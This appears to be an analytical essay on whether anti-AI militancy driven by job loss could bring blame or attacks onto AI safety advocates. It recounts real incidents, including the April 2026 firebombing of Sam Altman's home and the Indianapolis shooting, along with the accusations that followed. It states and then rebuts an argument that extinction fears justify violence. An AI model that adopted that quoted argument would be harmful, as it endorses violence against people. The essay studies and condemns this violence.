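# How labor-driven anti-AI militancy could affect AI safety advocates

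## Who is involved, and what anti-AI violence has looked like so far

Labor-driven anti-AI militancy is confrontational action against artificial intelligence by people angry over lost jobs, pay or working conditions. It ranges from unlawful sabotage to violence and excludes lawful strikes and marches. As of late 2026, it is mostly a forecast, but it could affect AI safety advocates, the people and groups who campaign to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They want some of the same limits on the industry as angry workers do, but mainly because of existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or that humans permanently lose control of it. If displaced workers started burning data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, the public might blame the advocates, or the attackers might treat the advocates as part of the industry. The advocates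 might also have recent ties to the attackers, such as a joint letter signed with their union the month before.

Anger over jobs is widespread and has some basis. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) cites a Gallup finding that 61 percent of Americans expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. It also cites Stanford researchers who found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers since generative AI came into wide use. That figure accounts for problems at individual firms.

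### The parties

AI safety advocates are a small and varied group. Some work at research non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and others at policy groups that draft bills and lobby legislators. The most visible advocates protest. PauseAI wants a halt to the development of the most powerful models, and Stop AI has blocked the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats both groups as voicing genuine public concern, not as extremists. Much of the field's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do the most good, which gives advocates social ties to the technology world that a laid-off call-center worker does not have.

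Some AI companies also present themselves as safety-minded. Former OpenAI employees founded the best-known of them, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These companies share the advocates' stated fear of AI but also sell it. Many advocates see that as a contradiction, and some protest outside the companies' offices. An angry outsider may not notice this disagreement.

Unions have officers, contracts, a treasury and a legal right to strike, so they have a lot to lose if a member commits arson. They also disagree about AI, since construction unions get work from data centers. Workers with a grievance and no union have nobody to speak for them or tell them to stop. The American software developers and customer-service agents in the Stanford figures mostly don't belong to a union.

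### Strikes, protest, sabotage and violence

A strike is a collective refusal to work. Marches, petitions and crowded zoning hearings are lawful protest, and they make up nearly all of the opposition to AI so far. Protests can still lead to arrests. Martindale (2026), in *Over 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers*, reports almost 40 arrests in the American data center backlash for the year to early August. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe arrests of residents at public meetings. Such arrests are weak evidence of violence, but the same report also describes threats against local officials, which are more serious.

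Other tactics disrupt without destroying. Activists in San Francisco and elsewhere put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless taxis, which confuses the sensors and stops the car until the cone is removed. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes this "coning" as an established protest tactic. Sabotage does lasting damage to property, and it can endanger people even when the saboteur doesn't want to hurt anyone, as when somebody burns a city's power cables in January. Violence in the narrow sense is force against people.

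Terrorism cuts across these categories. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defines it in a fairly standard way as premeditated violence, or the threat of it, by people outside government who want to achieve political goals through a broad psychological effect (CSIS, 2025). Coning does not meet this definition, and neither does a sacked worker burning down a warehouse to get even with a manager. Terrorism databases could therefore miss much labor-driven militancy.

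A group can have radical aims without using violence. The Lowy Institute gives the example of Anti-Tech Revolution, which wants to dismantle the whole technological system by legal and non-violent methods. That goal goes far beyond what PauseAI wants.

### Three kinds of grievance

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, supplied the framework that most of the recent analyses borrow. Lubrano (2025) introduced the book behind it, *Stop the Machines*, with the premise that opposition to technology could become a major driver of political violence. Lubrano sorts the fears behind that opposition under three headings, which The Soufan Center summarizes plainly:

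- Material grievances concern employment and livelihoods.
- Ontological grievances concern what people are and where they belong. Technology, on this view, wears away social ties and our connection to nature.
- Existential grievances concern survival itself, and rest on a belief that certain technologies are incompatible with humanity.

Labor grievances are the clearest example of material grievances. When a company replaces its support staff with a chatbot, the staff lose their wages. Some of the harm is also ontological, because a translator whose trade disappears loses both income and the status that came with the skill.

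Fear of extinction is not a material grievance, because nobody has lost anything yet and compensating displaced workers would not reduce the danger. It also fits badly among the existential grievances, despite the name. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes the typical anti-technology extremist as someone who sees all technology as one "mega-machine" and wants to eradicate it. The typical AI safety advocate, who is quite often a programmer, wants certain models delayed until somebody can show that they are safe.

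Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, adapted Lubrano's scheme to AI in April 2026. As Tech Policy Press summarizes it, the new version has three domains: the economic order, state and institutional power, and the social and personal fabric. Job loss falls under the economic order, and existential risk falls under state and institutional power, alongside governments' failure to regulate. Veilleux-Lepage treats existential risk as a special case because the harm lies entirely in the future. Someone motivated by it is trying to prevent harm, while a displaced worker is responding to harm that has already happened.

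However, both can end up targeting the same people, which Veilleux-Lepage explains by what he calls the accountability gap. As the Soufan Center describes it, AI systems spread decisions over so many people that no individual clearly made the harmful one. Angry people then look for somebody visible to target, or for a building. Veilleux-Lepage told Newsweek, in an interview that the Miami Herald carried, that the opposition is "better understood as a grievance structure than a movement". That seems right to me as a description of the causes, but outsiders will tend to see a movement anyway, which is the root of the advocates' problem.

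### The record of attacks

Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, describes seven attacks and plots between November 2025 and April 2026.

| Date and place | What happened | Motive on record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Meudon, France | Arson at the building site of an AI campus for the data center company Equinix | Anarchist cell: Equinix's alleged part in surveillance and in the war in Gaza |
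| January 2026, Berlin | Attack on power cables; 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost power | Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network: fossil fuels and AI's demand for electricity |
| 3 April 2026, Rome | Arrest of a 26-year-old who was allegedly preparing terrorist acts | Anarcho-primitivism, which calls for a return to pre-industrial life |
| 6 April 2026, Indianapolis | Shots at a city councilman's home | Reported anger over a planned data center |
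| 7 April 2026, Pisa, Italy | Incendiary devices at the building site of a university technology center | Anarchist cell: links between research and war |
| 7 April 2026, near Bourges, France | Incendiary devices at electrical sites that supply arms factories | Anarchist cell: links between technology and war |
| 10 April 2026, San Francisco | Firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Fear that AI threatens human existence |

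Five of the seven incidents trace back to various kinds of anarchists, one to a local planning dispute, and one to existential fear. Job loss does not appear as the motive in any of them. The label "anti-AI" fits the set only loosely, because the Pisa and Bourges attackers were angry about weapons and the Rome suspect was angry about modern civilization.

Nobody in the incidents listed here from the following months acted over a lost job either. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) lists a township treasurer in Michigan who resigned in May, citing death threats, while a contested data center was being built. In June the authorities disrupted a plot to kill senior officials at a White House event, and the plotters' many grievances included data centers' water use. In July the Dutch branch of the climate group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons of hydrogen peroxide and acetic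 acid at a Microsoft data center, over electricity use and the power of the very rich.

This record contains no documented attacks by people who blamed AI for taking their work, but it may have missed some. Lubrano points out that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists, and that existing databases file many of them under "anarchist" or "environmentalist". Motives are also often unclear. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) could tie only 35 incidents, 48 percent of its total, to an extremist ideology or to subcultures that celebrate violence for its own sake. Whoever shot at the house in Indianapolis left a note that read only "No Data Centers", which could reflect almost any grievance, including a labor one.

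Two events come close to labor-driven violence against AI. Federal prosecutors allege that Chamel Abdulkarim, a warehouse worker in Ontario, California, set fire to a Kimberly-Clark distribution center in April 2026 and filmed himself complaining about low pay while he did it. The fire caused an estimated $500 million in damage. Abdulkarim did not mention AI. In Nepal in 2025, during protests over corruption, inequality and unemployment, demonstrators set fire to a data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. The Soufan Center notes that it was not an AI data center. No known attack has yet combined a labor grievance with an AI target, though one is easy to imagine.

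The labor motive is easier to find online. The Soufan Center found that calls to destroy data centers before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in hostile talk about the centers in 2025. By July 2026, after a year of monitoring X and Reddit, it found that the general opposition focused mainly on electricity and water, with jobs as one of several broader worries about AI. It counted hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of the total, and the direct threats of violence were mostly about infrastructure.

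The forecast assumes that this talk will harden as layoffs spread. The Soufan Center wrote in May 2026 that the true scale of violent resistance would probably become clear as job displacement accelerates. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* includes a worker who believes that automation destroyed their livelihood among its possible attackers. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe 2026), published by CSIS in October, compares the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. The forecast is plausible, but the Gallup figure suggests that fear for jobs is not nearly enough to produce an attacker. Three in five Americans expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, yet as far as anyone can tell, none of them has attacked anything for that reason. Actual job loss on a large scale might have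 a different effect, but it has not happened yet.

### How the violence could reach AI safety advocates

Blame has the fewest preconditions, since it needs only an attack and an accuser. Evidence for it would have to show both that officials, executives or newspapers tied an attack to advocates who had no part in it, and that the accusation harmed those advocates, for example because donors withdrew, legislators stopped returning calls or police started watching meetings. The attacker's motive also matters. The suspect in the Altman attack had posted on the Discord server of a group that wants to pause AI, The Soufan Center reports, so accusers had a real connection to point to, even though the group disowned the violence. If advocates were blamed for an attack by a warehouse worker who was angry about being laid off and had no such connection, that would be much better evidence of collective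 blame, the habit of holding a whole group responsible for what one real or supposed member did.

There are signs that some people already confuse support for regulation with extremism. Veilleux-Lepage told The National (2026) that technology executives have far too often treated regulation as a concession to anti-technology extremism. In the same article, Lubrano defended the right of people whom progress harms to help shape it. Two specialists therefore take this confusion seriously, but neither statement shows that it has harmed any advocate. Violence could also help moderates by making them look like reasonable negotiating partners. Sociologists call a change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its radicals a radical flank effect. Support can rise or fall, so a fair test has to look for both.

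Attackers would target AI safety advocates only if they saw them as part of the industry. Evidence of this would be threats against advocates' staff, offices or conferences, or their names on an attacker's list, together with a reason that mentions their work on safety. Without the reason, the case is ambiguous, because attackers have gone after technology researchers for decades; Lubrano cites the killing of a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011. Veilleux-Lepage expects attackers to move to softer targets as executives hire more guards, and The Soufan Center already sees this in the threats against local officials. Small non-profits are also soft targets, but The Soufan Center describes threats against data centers, councils, planning commissions and construction companies, and mentions none against AI safety advocates.

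Harm through an alliance is the hardest to demonstrate. Advocates and a union would first have to form a safety–labor coalition, meaning an agreement to back the same bill, demand or campaign. People in the union, or close to it, would then have to turn to sabotage or violence. The advocates would also have to lose more than advocates who had stayed out of the coalition, since a bad enough attack might hurt every critic of AI. Any assessment would have to weigh that loss against what the union had brought, such as members, votes and officers with the authority to restrain angry people. No dispute over AI has yet involved all of these steps, so the evidence has to come partly from older labor conflicts.

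## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, and how AI safety advocates came to be blamed

The attack on Sam Altman's home is the clearest case so far of AI safety advocates being blamed for someone else's violence. It is an imperfect guide to the aftermath of a labor-driven attack, because the suspect wrote about human extinction and had an account on an AI safety group's chat server. But it shows who makes such accusations, how soon, and on how much evidence.

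### What happened

The fullest account is FBI agent Villalobos's (2026) sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint*. Villalobos alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. The top of a driveway gate caught fire, and nobody reported an injury. At about 5 a.m., Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told the guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

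The document, which he apparently wrote himself, has three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that someone who urges others to kill must lead by example. He also listed names and addresses of people who appear to be AI companies' chief executives, board members and investors. The second part is about "our impending extinction" and the danger AI poses to humanity. The third is a letter to Altman in case he survived. As Villalobos describes it, the document does not discuss jobs or pay.

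His online history supports the same conclusion. He joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says none of his messages explicitly called for violence, though its moderators found one ambiguous and warned him about it. He held no role in the group and went to none of its events.

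*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after the group told him it would. He brought up "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast about AI. The phrase, quoted in Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

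Moreno-Gama faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. The Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) also says that prosecutors will treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. California brought eight more charges, including two of attempted murder (Courthouse News, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5 (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). Police have also looked for a possible accomplice, a young woman who phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for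 a late checkout. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) also reports that a housekeeper later found a gun in a room registered to him.

The two sides disagree about his state of mind. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said in April that there was no evidence of mental illness and that he understood his mission. His public defender says he was in acute psychosis. At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), though the defense was not pursuing it at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If the defense is right about the psychosis, it is much harder to tell what the ideas contributed, because someone in that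 condition may fixate on any frightening idea he comes across.

### The shooting two days later

At about 1:40 a.m. on Sunday, April 12, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot near Altman's property. Police arrested two people in their twenties, seized three firearms and booked both people for negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly, not necessarily at a target. An OpenAI spokesperson said the incident was unrelated to Altman (The Next Web, 2026). The police statement quoted by Gizmodo does not include a motive.

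This shooting has no known link to AI or to people who worry about extinction. Many commentators still counted it as the second attack on Altman in three days, and one of them used it against AI safety advocates. That is relevant to how advocates would fare after a labor-driven attack.

### Who blamed whom, and how soon

Soon after the news broke late on Friday, some of the tech industry's supporters in the White House and Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of sowing fear, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. On Sunday Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a tech investor, wrote on X that "the doomers", a mocking name for people who think that advanced AI may well kill everyone, should take a serious look at "what they have helped incite". He accused the whole community of incitement the day before prosecutors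 published the best evidence for that accusation, the federal complaint that describes the extinction document.

The harshest accusation came from The Dossier, a political newsletter. Its *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* blames the AI safety movement, although it concedes that investigators had not confirmed a motive. It names Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds much AI safety advocacy. It claims that their arguments give the movement a built-in incentive to commit political violence.

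By Monday evening *Fortune* had published an Associated Press story by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) with a headline calling the suspect a 20-year-old AI doomer. On Wednesday Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Weiss-Blatt granted that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American sister organization, never advocates violence, but complained that Elmore keeps "raising the stakes about doom".

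Others blamed the tone of the AI debate rather than a particular group. Jenkins, the district attorney, asked the nation on Monday to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI and its effects on society. On Tuesday Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told a San Francisco newspaper that some criticism of AI was not necessarily responsible and that such ideas have consequences. Lehane's colleague Jason Wolfe, who works on making OpenAI's models behave as intended, publicly objected to lumping all AI critics together as doomers. Duffy reports that Wolfe viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full.

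Altman responded more gently than most of the people who defended him. In a blog post on the day of the attack, he attributed criticism of the industry to sincere concern about very high stakes and asked for calmer rhetoric and tactics, Local News Matters reports.

The accusers could point to one earlier incident. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence, allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during the resulting argument, and then disappeared. Weiss-Blatt cites the episode as a warning sign that people ignored, though advocates did not entirely ignore it. Elmore had already expelled both of Stop AI's founders from PauseAI for wanting to break the law, Stop AI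 removed them in 2025, and at least one advocate phoned AI companies' security teams to warn them about Kirchner.

AI safety groups condemned the firebombing as quickly as they were blamed for it. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day. PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama from its server and published the facts about his account. It also disclosed that a moderator had begun deleting his messages before colleagues realized that investigators might want them.

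The blame is well documented, but harm from it is not. Elmore was traveling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began calling, and complained to Goldman of a smear. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about the association. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, worried that further attacks would make a peaceful movement look bad. Neither Goldman nor Duffy reports a canceled meeting or a lost donor, though both wrote within about a week of the attack, which is early for such damage to show. The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam even thought the movement was gaining leverage, which would be a positive radical flank effect.

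### Does believing in extinction license violence?

Behind the insults there is a real argument. The Dossier puts it as a question about consistency. If you think that a few companies are likely to kill everyone alive, and petitions and lobbying are failing, why stop at petitions? The newsletter concludes that the belief has "no logical ceiling on justified action". Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

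1. AI companies will probably cause human extinction unless somebody stops them.
2. Violence is justified if it is needed to prevent a sufficiently large harm.
3. Lawful methods are failing.
4. Therefore violence against AI companies is justified.

The Dossier ties the second premise to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever has the best consequences, and says that most effective altruists hold this view. But the argument doesn't need utilitarianism, since nearly everybody thinks you may use force to stop a murderer from killing a stranger. One post collected in Zvi's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* argues that it is incoherent to say that a man will cause human extinction and that no one may stop him by force. Other posters told advocates that their nonviolence proved they were cowards or didn't believe what they said. Anyone who accepts the argument can therefore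 dismiss any advocate as either dangerous or a fraud.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because they don't establish that violence would work. As Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, wrote in a reply that Zvi quotes, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." The argument is appealing because, if all eight billion people alive are at risk, an attack that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, far more than a firebomb is likely to take. But an attack that raised the chance by the same amount would cause 8,000 deaths in expectation, on top of the harm to its victims. Believing more firmly in the danger makes both possibilities more important but is not evidence for either.

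The comparison with stopping a murderer fails for the same reason. Force in defense of a stranger is ordinarily justified only when a killing is imminent and force is necessary to prevent it. Altman was asleep, so no killing was imminent, and OpenAI and its competitors in several countries would have continued their work without him.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay that predates the attack, gives many reasons to think violence would make extinction more likely. Thousands of researchers on several continents build AI, so attacks on individuals would move talent and money to safer places without stopping the work. Frightened executives might speed up. Laboratories would cite security as a reason to classify research and shut out auditors. The Chinese government, which does not tolerate private violence, would probably break off contact with any movement that used it,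 and much of the hope for an international agreement would be lost. The essay also predicts that a single act would probably brand the whole movement as extremist permanently, and that politicians would cancel meetings.

Most of this is plausible, but all eighteen or so considerations on the list point the same way, which is reason for some suspicion. The essay's author admits to leaving out the best case for violence for fear of being quoted out of context. A commenter asked why the essay assumes attacks on researchers and not on chip factories or computing clusters, which are harder to replace. The same commenter doubted the prediction about stigma, arguing that radical environmental groups have existed for decades without doing much harm to mainstream climate activism. Other advocates think a small number of arsons and spiked trees was enough to put the word "ecoterrorist" into the language.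 The events of April 2026 support parts of both views, since the stigma arrived within days but there is no sign yet that it is permanent.

A further problem with opposing violence only because it backfires is that anyone who becomes convinced it would work has no reason left to hold back. The Dossier can fairly ask what happens then, and a purely strategic pacifist has no good answer. Zvi, a blogger who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, answers that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". Most people who have believed in some enormous wrong have lived by a similar rule. Many millions of people think abortion kills a child, and nearly all of them respond by voting, marching and praying, though a few have bombed clinics.

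Accusers also tend to conflate private violence with law enforcement. They most often cite Yudkowsky's 2023 *Time* article, which called on governments to shut down advanced AI development and to use force against those who defied the ban. Every law ultimately rests on force, and wanting police to enforce a ban, even if one thinks that reckless, is different from asking a 20-year-old to carry out an attack with kerosene.

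Extinction beliefs don't logically justify violence, but constant talk of extinction could still make it more likely that some unstable person will attack. Weiss-Blatt says it does, and Abrams (2026) makes the case more carefully in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and more extreme acts, citing examples such as the Islamic State and the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. However, Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. A belief held by roughly 100 million adults may well contribute to violence, but if it produces only a handful of attackers, it is close to useless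 for predicting who will become violent.

It is also unclear which way the influence ran in this case. Zvi points out that Moreno-Gama may have picked up his fears on PauseAI's server, or may have gone there because he already had them. PauseAI argues that groups like it prevent violence by giving frightened people something peaceful to do and someone to urge restraint. That is a sensible aim, but Moreno-Gama's case is poor evidence that it works. He had access to peaceful activism for two years and didn't take it up, and Stop AI's firm answer about violence ended his posts but doesn't seem to have changed his mind. A better lesson comes from Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He thought it wrong to blame the community, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that arguments about stakes this high are easy to misread as a justification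 for extreme action, so preventing radicalization has to be continuous work.

### The applause, which was about something else

Officials blamed people who fear extinction, but that fear had little to do with why others cheered the attack. Duffy found users on X who called the attack justified, and one who called Moreno-Gama and Mangione heroes. A user of an anti-AI Reddit forum predicted many more such episodes if companies kept turning human life into a commodity. Zvi found the Instagram comments the scariest reaction because they came from the general public, whose reasons had nothing to do with existential risk. They reminded Zvi of the response to the UnitedHealthcare killing.

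Jasmine Sun, who writes about the politics of technology, built a theory on this reaction in *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026). Sun defines AI populism as the view that AI is an elite political project to be resisted, one that out-of-touch billionaires push on an unwilling public to lay people off and surveil them. Sun admits not knowing what motivated the attacker, but thinks several years of anti-elite and nihilistic feeling in American politics are probably turning into anger at AI billionaires, especially among young people who hear that AI is the reason they can't find work.

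Some people took the firebombing as a product of extinction fears, and others as a blow against the rich. The first reading has far better evidence as an account of the attacker's motive, since it rests on a document he was carrying. The evidence for the second is a selection of posts that journalists and bloggers happened to notice. Nobody has counted them, and they show how people reacted to the attack, not why he did it. But the two readings overlap more than either side acknowledges. A newsletter under Moreno-Gama's name, which Sun quotes, called AI executives psychopaths who gamble with readers' children and are "almost nothing like you". The fear in that passage comes from AI safety, but the resentment could have come from anybody, including someone who had just lost a job to a chatbot.

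Some people applauded the attacker even without any stated labor grievance, so a laid-off worker who firebombed an executive's house would probably get more applause.

### What makes collective blame stronger

Psychologists have studied how blame spreads from a wrongdoer to a group, though mostly with groups very unlike AI safety advocates. *A Case of Collective Responsibility* (Brian Lickel, Toni Schmader and David Hamilton, 2003) asked people who else was to blame for the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, in which two students killed twelve other students and a teacher. The more participants saw a group connected with the killers as a tight, coherent unit, the more responsible they held it. The beliefs that the group had encouraged the shootings, or could have prevented them and didn't, accounted for much of this link. This was a survey about a single event, so it can't prove that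 seeming close-knit causes blame.

Both of those beliefs appeared in April. By using the word "incite", Krishnan claimed that advocates had encouraged the attack, while people who asked about the Discord server were asking whether PauseAI could have prevented it. PauseAI addressed both by pointing out that the suspect had no role in the group and that moderators had warned him. The word "doomers" also made a scattered collection of think tanks, bloggers and protesters sound like one organization.

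Emile Bruneau, Nour Kteily and Ana Urbiola tested a way to reduce collective blame in *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims* (2020). They assigned participants in Spain to either a short exercise or a matched control condition. The exercise highlighted the inconsistency of blaming Muslims in general for an attack by one Muslim but not blaming one's own group for an attack by one of its members. Those who did the exercise blamed Muslims less and were less hostile to them than the control group, and the difference remained one month and one year later. It was larger among people who care about being consistent.

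Advocates and their sympathizers used the same approach without help from psychologists. After Krishnan's post, X users replied that AI executives have often warned of disaster too. It is unknown whether this changed any minds, and Krishnan and the White House did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions. The experiment suggests that the approach could work on an ordinary reader who wants to be fair. It is less likely to work on an official with a policy to defend. It is also easier to excuse a Muslim, who was usually born into the faith, than a member of PauseAI, who joined because of the ideas that the accusers object to.

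### The same attack by a laid-off worker

In a hypothetical labor-driven version of the attack, the same man throws the same bottle at the same gate, but he has never written about extinction or visited an AI safety forum. He lost his call center job to a chatbot, and his document is about rent.

| Accusation in April | What it depends on | After a labor attack |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnan: doomers helped incite the attack | A link between the attacker and people who warn of extinction | Loses its basis, unless "doomer" comes to mean any critic of AI |
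| The Dossier: extinction beliefs put no limit on justified action | An attacker trying to prevent extinction | Fails |
| Weiss-Blatt: apocalyptic talk radicalizes anxious followers | An attacker who took that talk in | Mostly fails, unless forecasts of mass unemployment count as apocalyptic |
| Jenkins: incendiary rhetoric about AI needs reflection | Heated public debate | Survives word for word |
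| Lehane: some criticism of AI has consequences | An attacker who had heard such criticism | Survives |

The accusations that single out AI safety advocates depend on their warnings about human extinction, so most would not apply to an attack over jobs. The Dossier says that it does not target the claim that AI is economically disruptive. Vaguer criticism of anyone who makes AI sound frightening would still apply, but it would fall first on those who had warned most loudly about jobs, such as union leaders, left-wing politicians and perhaps journalists.

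AI companies ought to share the blame. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that industry leaders, including Altman, have said that AI could cause mass unemployment, and that critics and protest groups cite similar scenarios. An accuser could therefore quote a safety group's warning about jobs after the attack. But for years safety advocates said little about jobs. When Sun told AI safety people in early 2025 about being interested in labor, one replied that they didn't worry much about short-term harms. Some of their organizations have since begun to say more about it. Still, workers who fear losing their jobs are much more likely to have heard about the risk from an executive on television than from an AI safety nonprofit.

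The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence*, published the day after the attack, shows how those forecasts sound to the people they are about. Its author, who calls himself levelheaded and condemns the violence, writes that whenever he hears Altman or Anthropic's Dario Amodei say he could lose his job, he thinks that they are the ones doing this. He expects violence to escalate once enough people feel that they have no place in the future and nothing to lose. An executive who predicts mass layoffs is describing the effects of technology that the company intends to sell. A furious worker has less reason to resent the same prediction from an AI safety advocate, who is also demanding a slowdown. The reply that company leaders make such predictions more loudly would therefore be stronger after a labor attack than it was in April.

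All of this assumes that accusers look at the evidence first, and the shooting of April 12 is a reason to doubt that. It resembled the hypothetical labor attack in that there was no known writing about extinction, no known account on anyone's server, and no known motive. The Dossier still presented it as part of a wave of violence by the doomers' followers. The firebombing two days earlier made that much easier, and a labor attack without a similar attack just before it might not be treated the same way. But if it came soon after another attack by someone who feared extinction, or if its motive stayed unclear for a weekend, accusers would have time to fit it into the story they already had.

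The least realistic part of the hypothetical is that the attacker has no Discord account. PauseAI's server is open to anyone, and in April commentators called a man a PauseAI activist because he had posted 34 messages there over two years, though he had never attended an event. If AI safety groups succeed in bringing in workers who are angry about their jobs, more such workers will be on the groups' servers and mailing lists. If one of them turned violent, a reporter would probably find the account the same day.

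## The Indianapolis shooting, and the official label that covers every kind of anti-AI violence

Four days before the firebombing in San Francisco, someone shot at a politician's house in Indianapolis, apparently over a data center. Nothing known about the attack connects it to fears of human extinction, so it is a rough test of whether people blame AI safety advocates for attacks that seem to have other motives. If people did, advocates should expect blame after almost any attack on the AI industry, including one by a laid-off worker.

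### Thirteen shots and a three-word note

On April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of Ron Gibson, a Democrat on the Indianapolis City-County Council, and left a note on the doorstep that read "No Data Centers". Gibson says that the gunfire woke him shortly before 1 a.m. According to Moneywise, he went back to bed and noticed the bullet holes only hours later, when he came home from the gym. His eight-year-old son was also at home, but nobody was injured. Mirror Indy (2026) quotes Gibson as saying that the shots struck a few steps from the table where the boy had played with his Legos the day before.

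A week earlier, city officials had approved rezoning for a data center in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood in Gibson's district. Metrobloks, a California developer, wants to build it on 14 acres. Residents had protested for months. According to Gizmodo, they told reporters that earlier industry had polluted the area and left lead in the soil, while Gibson, the target of the attack, argued that the project would create jobs. The residents' grievance was material, since it concerned their living conditions, but it was not about work.

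Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident" and had not identified a suspect, according to CBS News. The FBI joined the investigation. Moneywise reported that nobody had been arrested by Thursday morning, and a later account by the Counter Extremism Project does not mention an arrest. Any inference about the motive therefore relies on three words and the timing of a zoning decision. The shooter could be a resident worried about lead, an anarchist from another state, or somebody with a private grudge who wanted to mislead the police.

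### Who took the blame

The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a new trade group in Washington, blamed people who oppose data centers without knowing who had fired the shots. Its co-chairs, former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former congressman Garret Graves, accused them of "increasingly heated and false language" and added, "This rhetoric has consequences." Heatmap, which quotes the statement, objects to the word "false" because data centers can harm the environment and raise the cost of living, but agrees that a volatile situation seems to be developing online. A few days later, others made nearly the same argument against the "doomers".

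Protect Martindale Brightwood, a group that neighborhood residents formed to fight the project, condemned the shooting the same day and said it would not let violence "define this movement".

No one is known to have accused AI safety advocates over the Indianapolis shooting alone. The first reports treated it as a planning dispute that turned violent. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) put it in the context of widespread opposition in the county, which had never before led to violence, and Fortune (2026) put it in the context of a national backlash against AI infrastructure. Both articles appeared on April 7, before anyone could have connected the shooting to Sam Altman.

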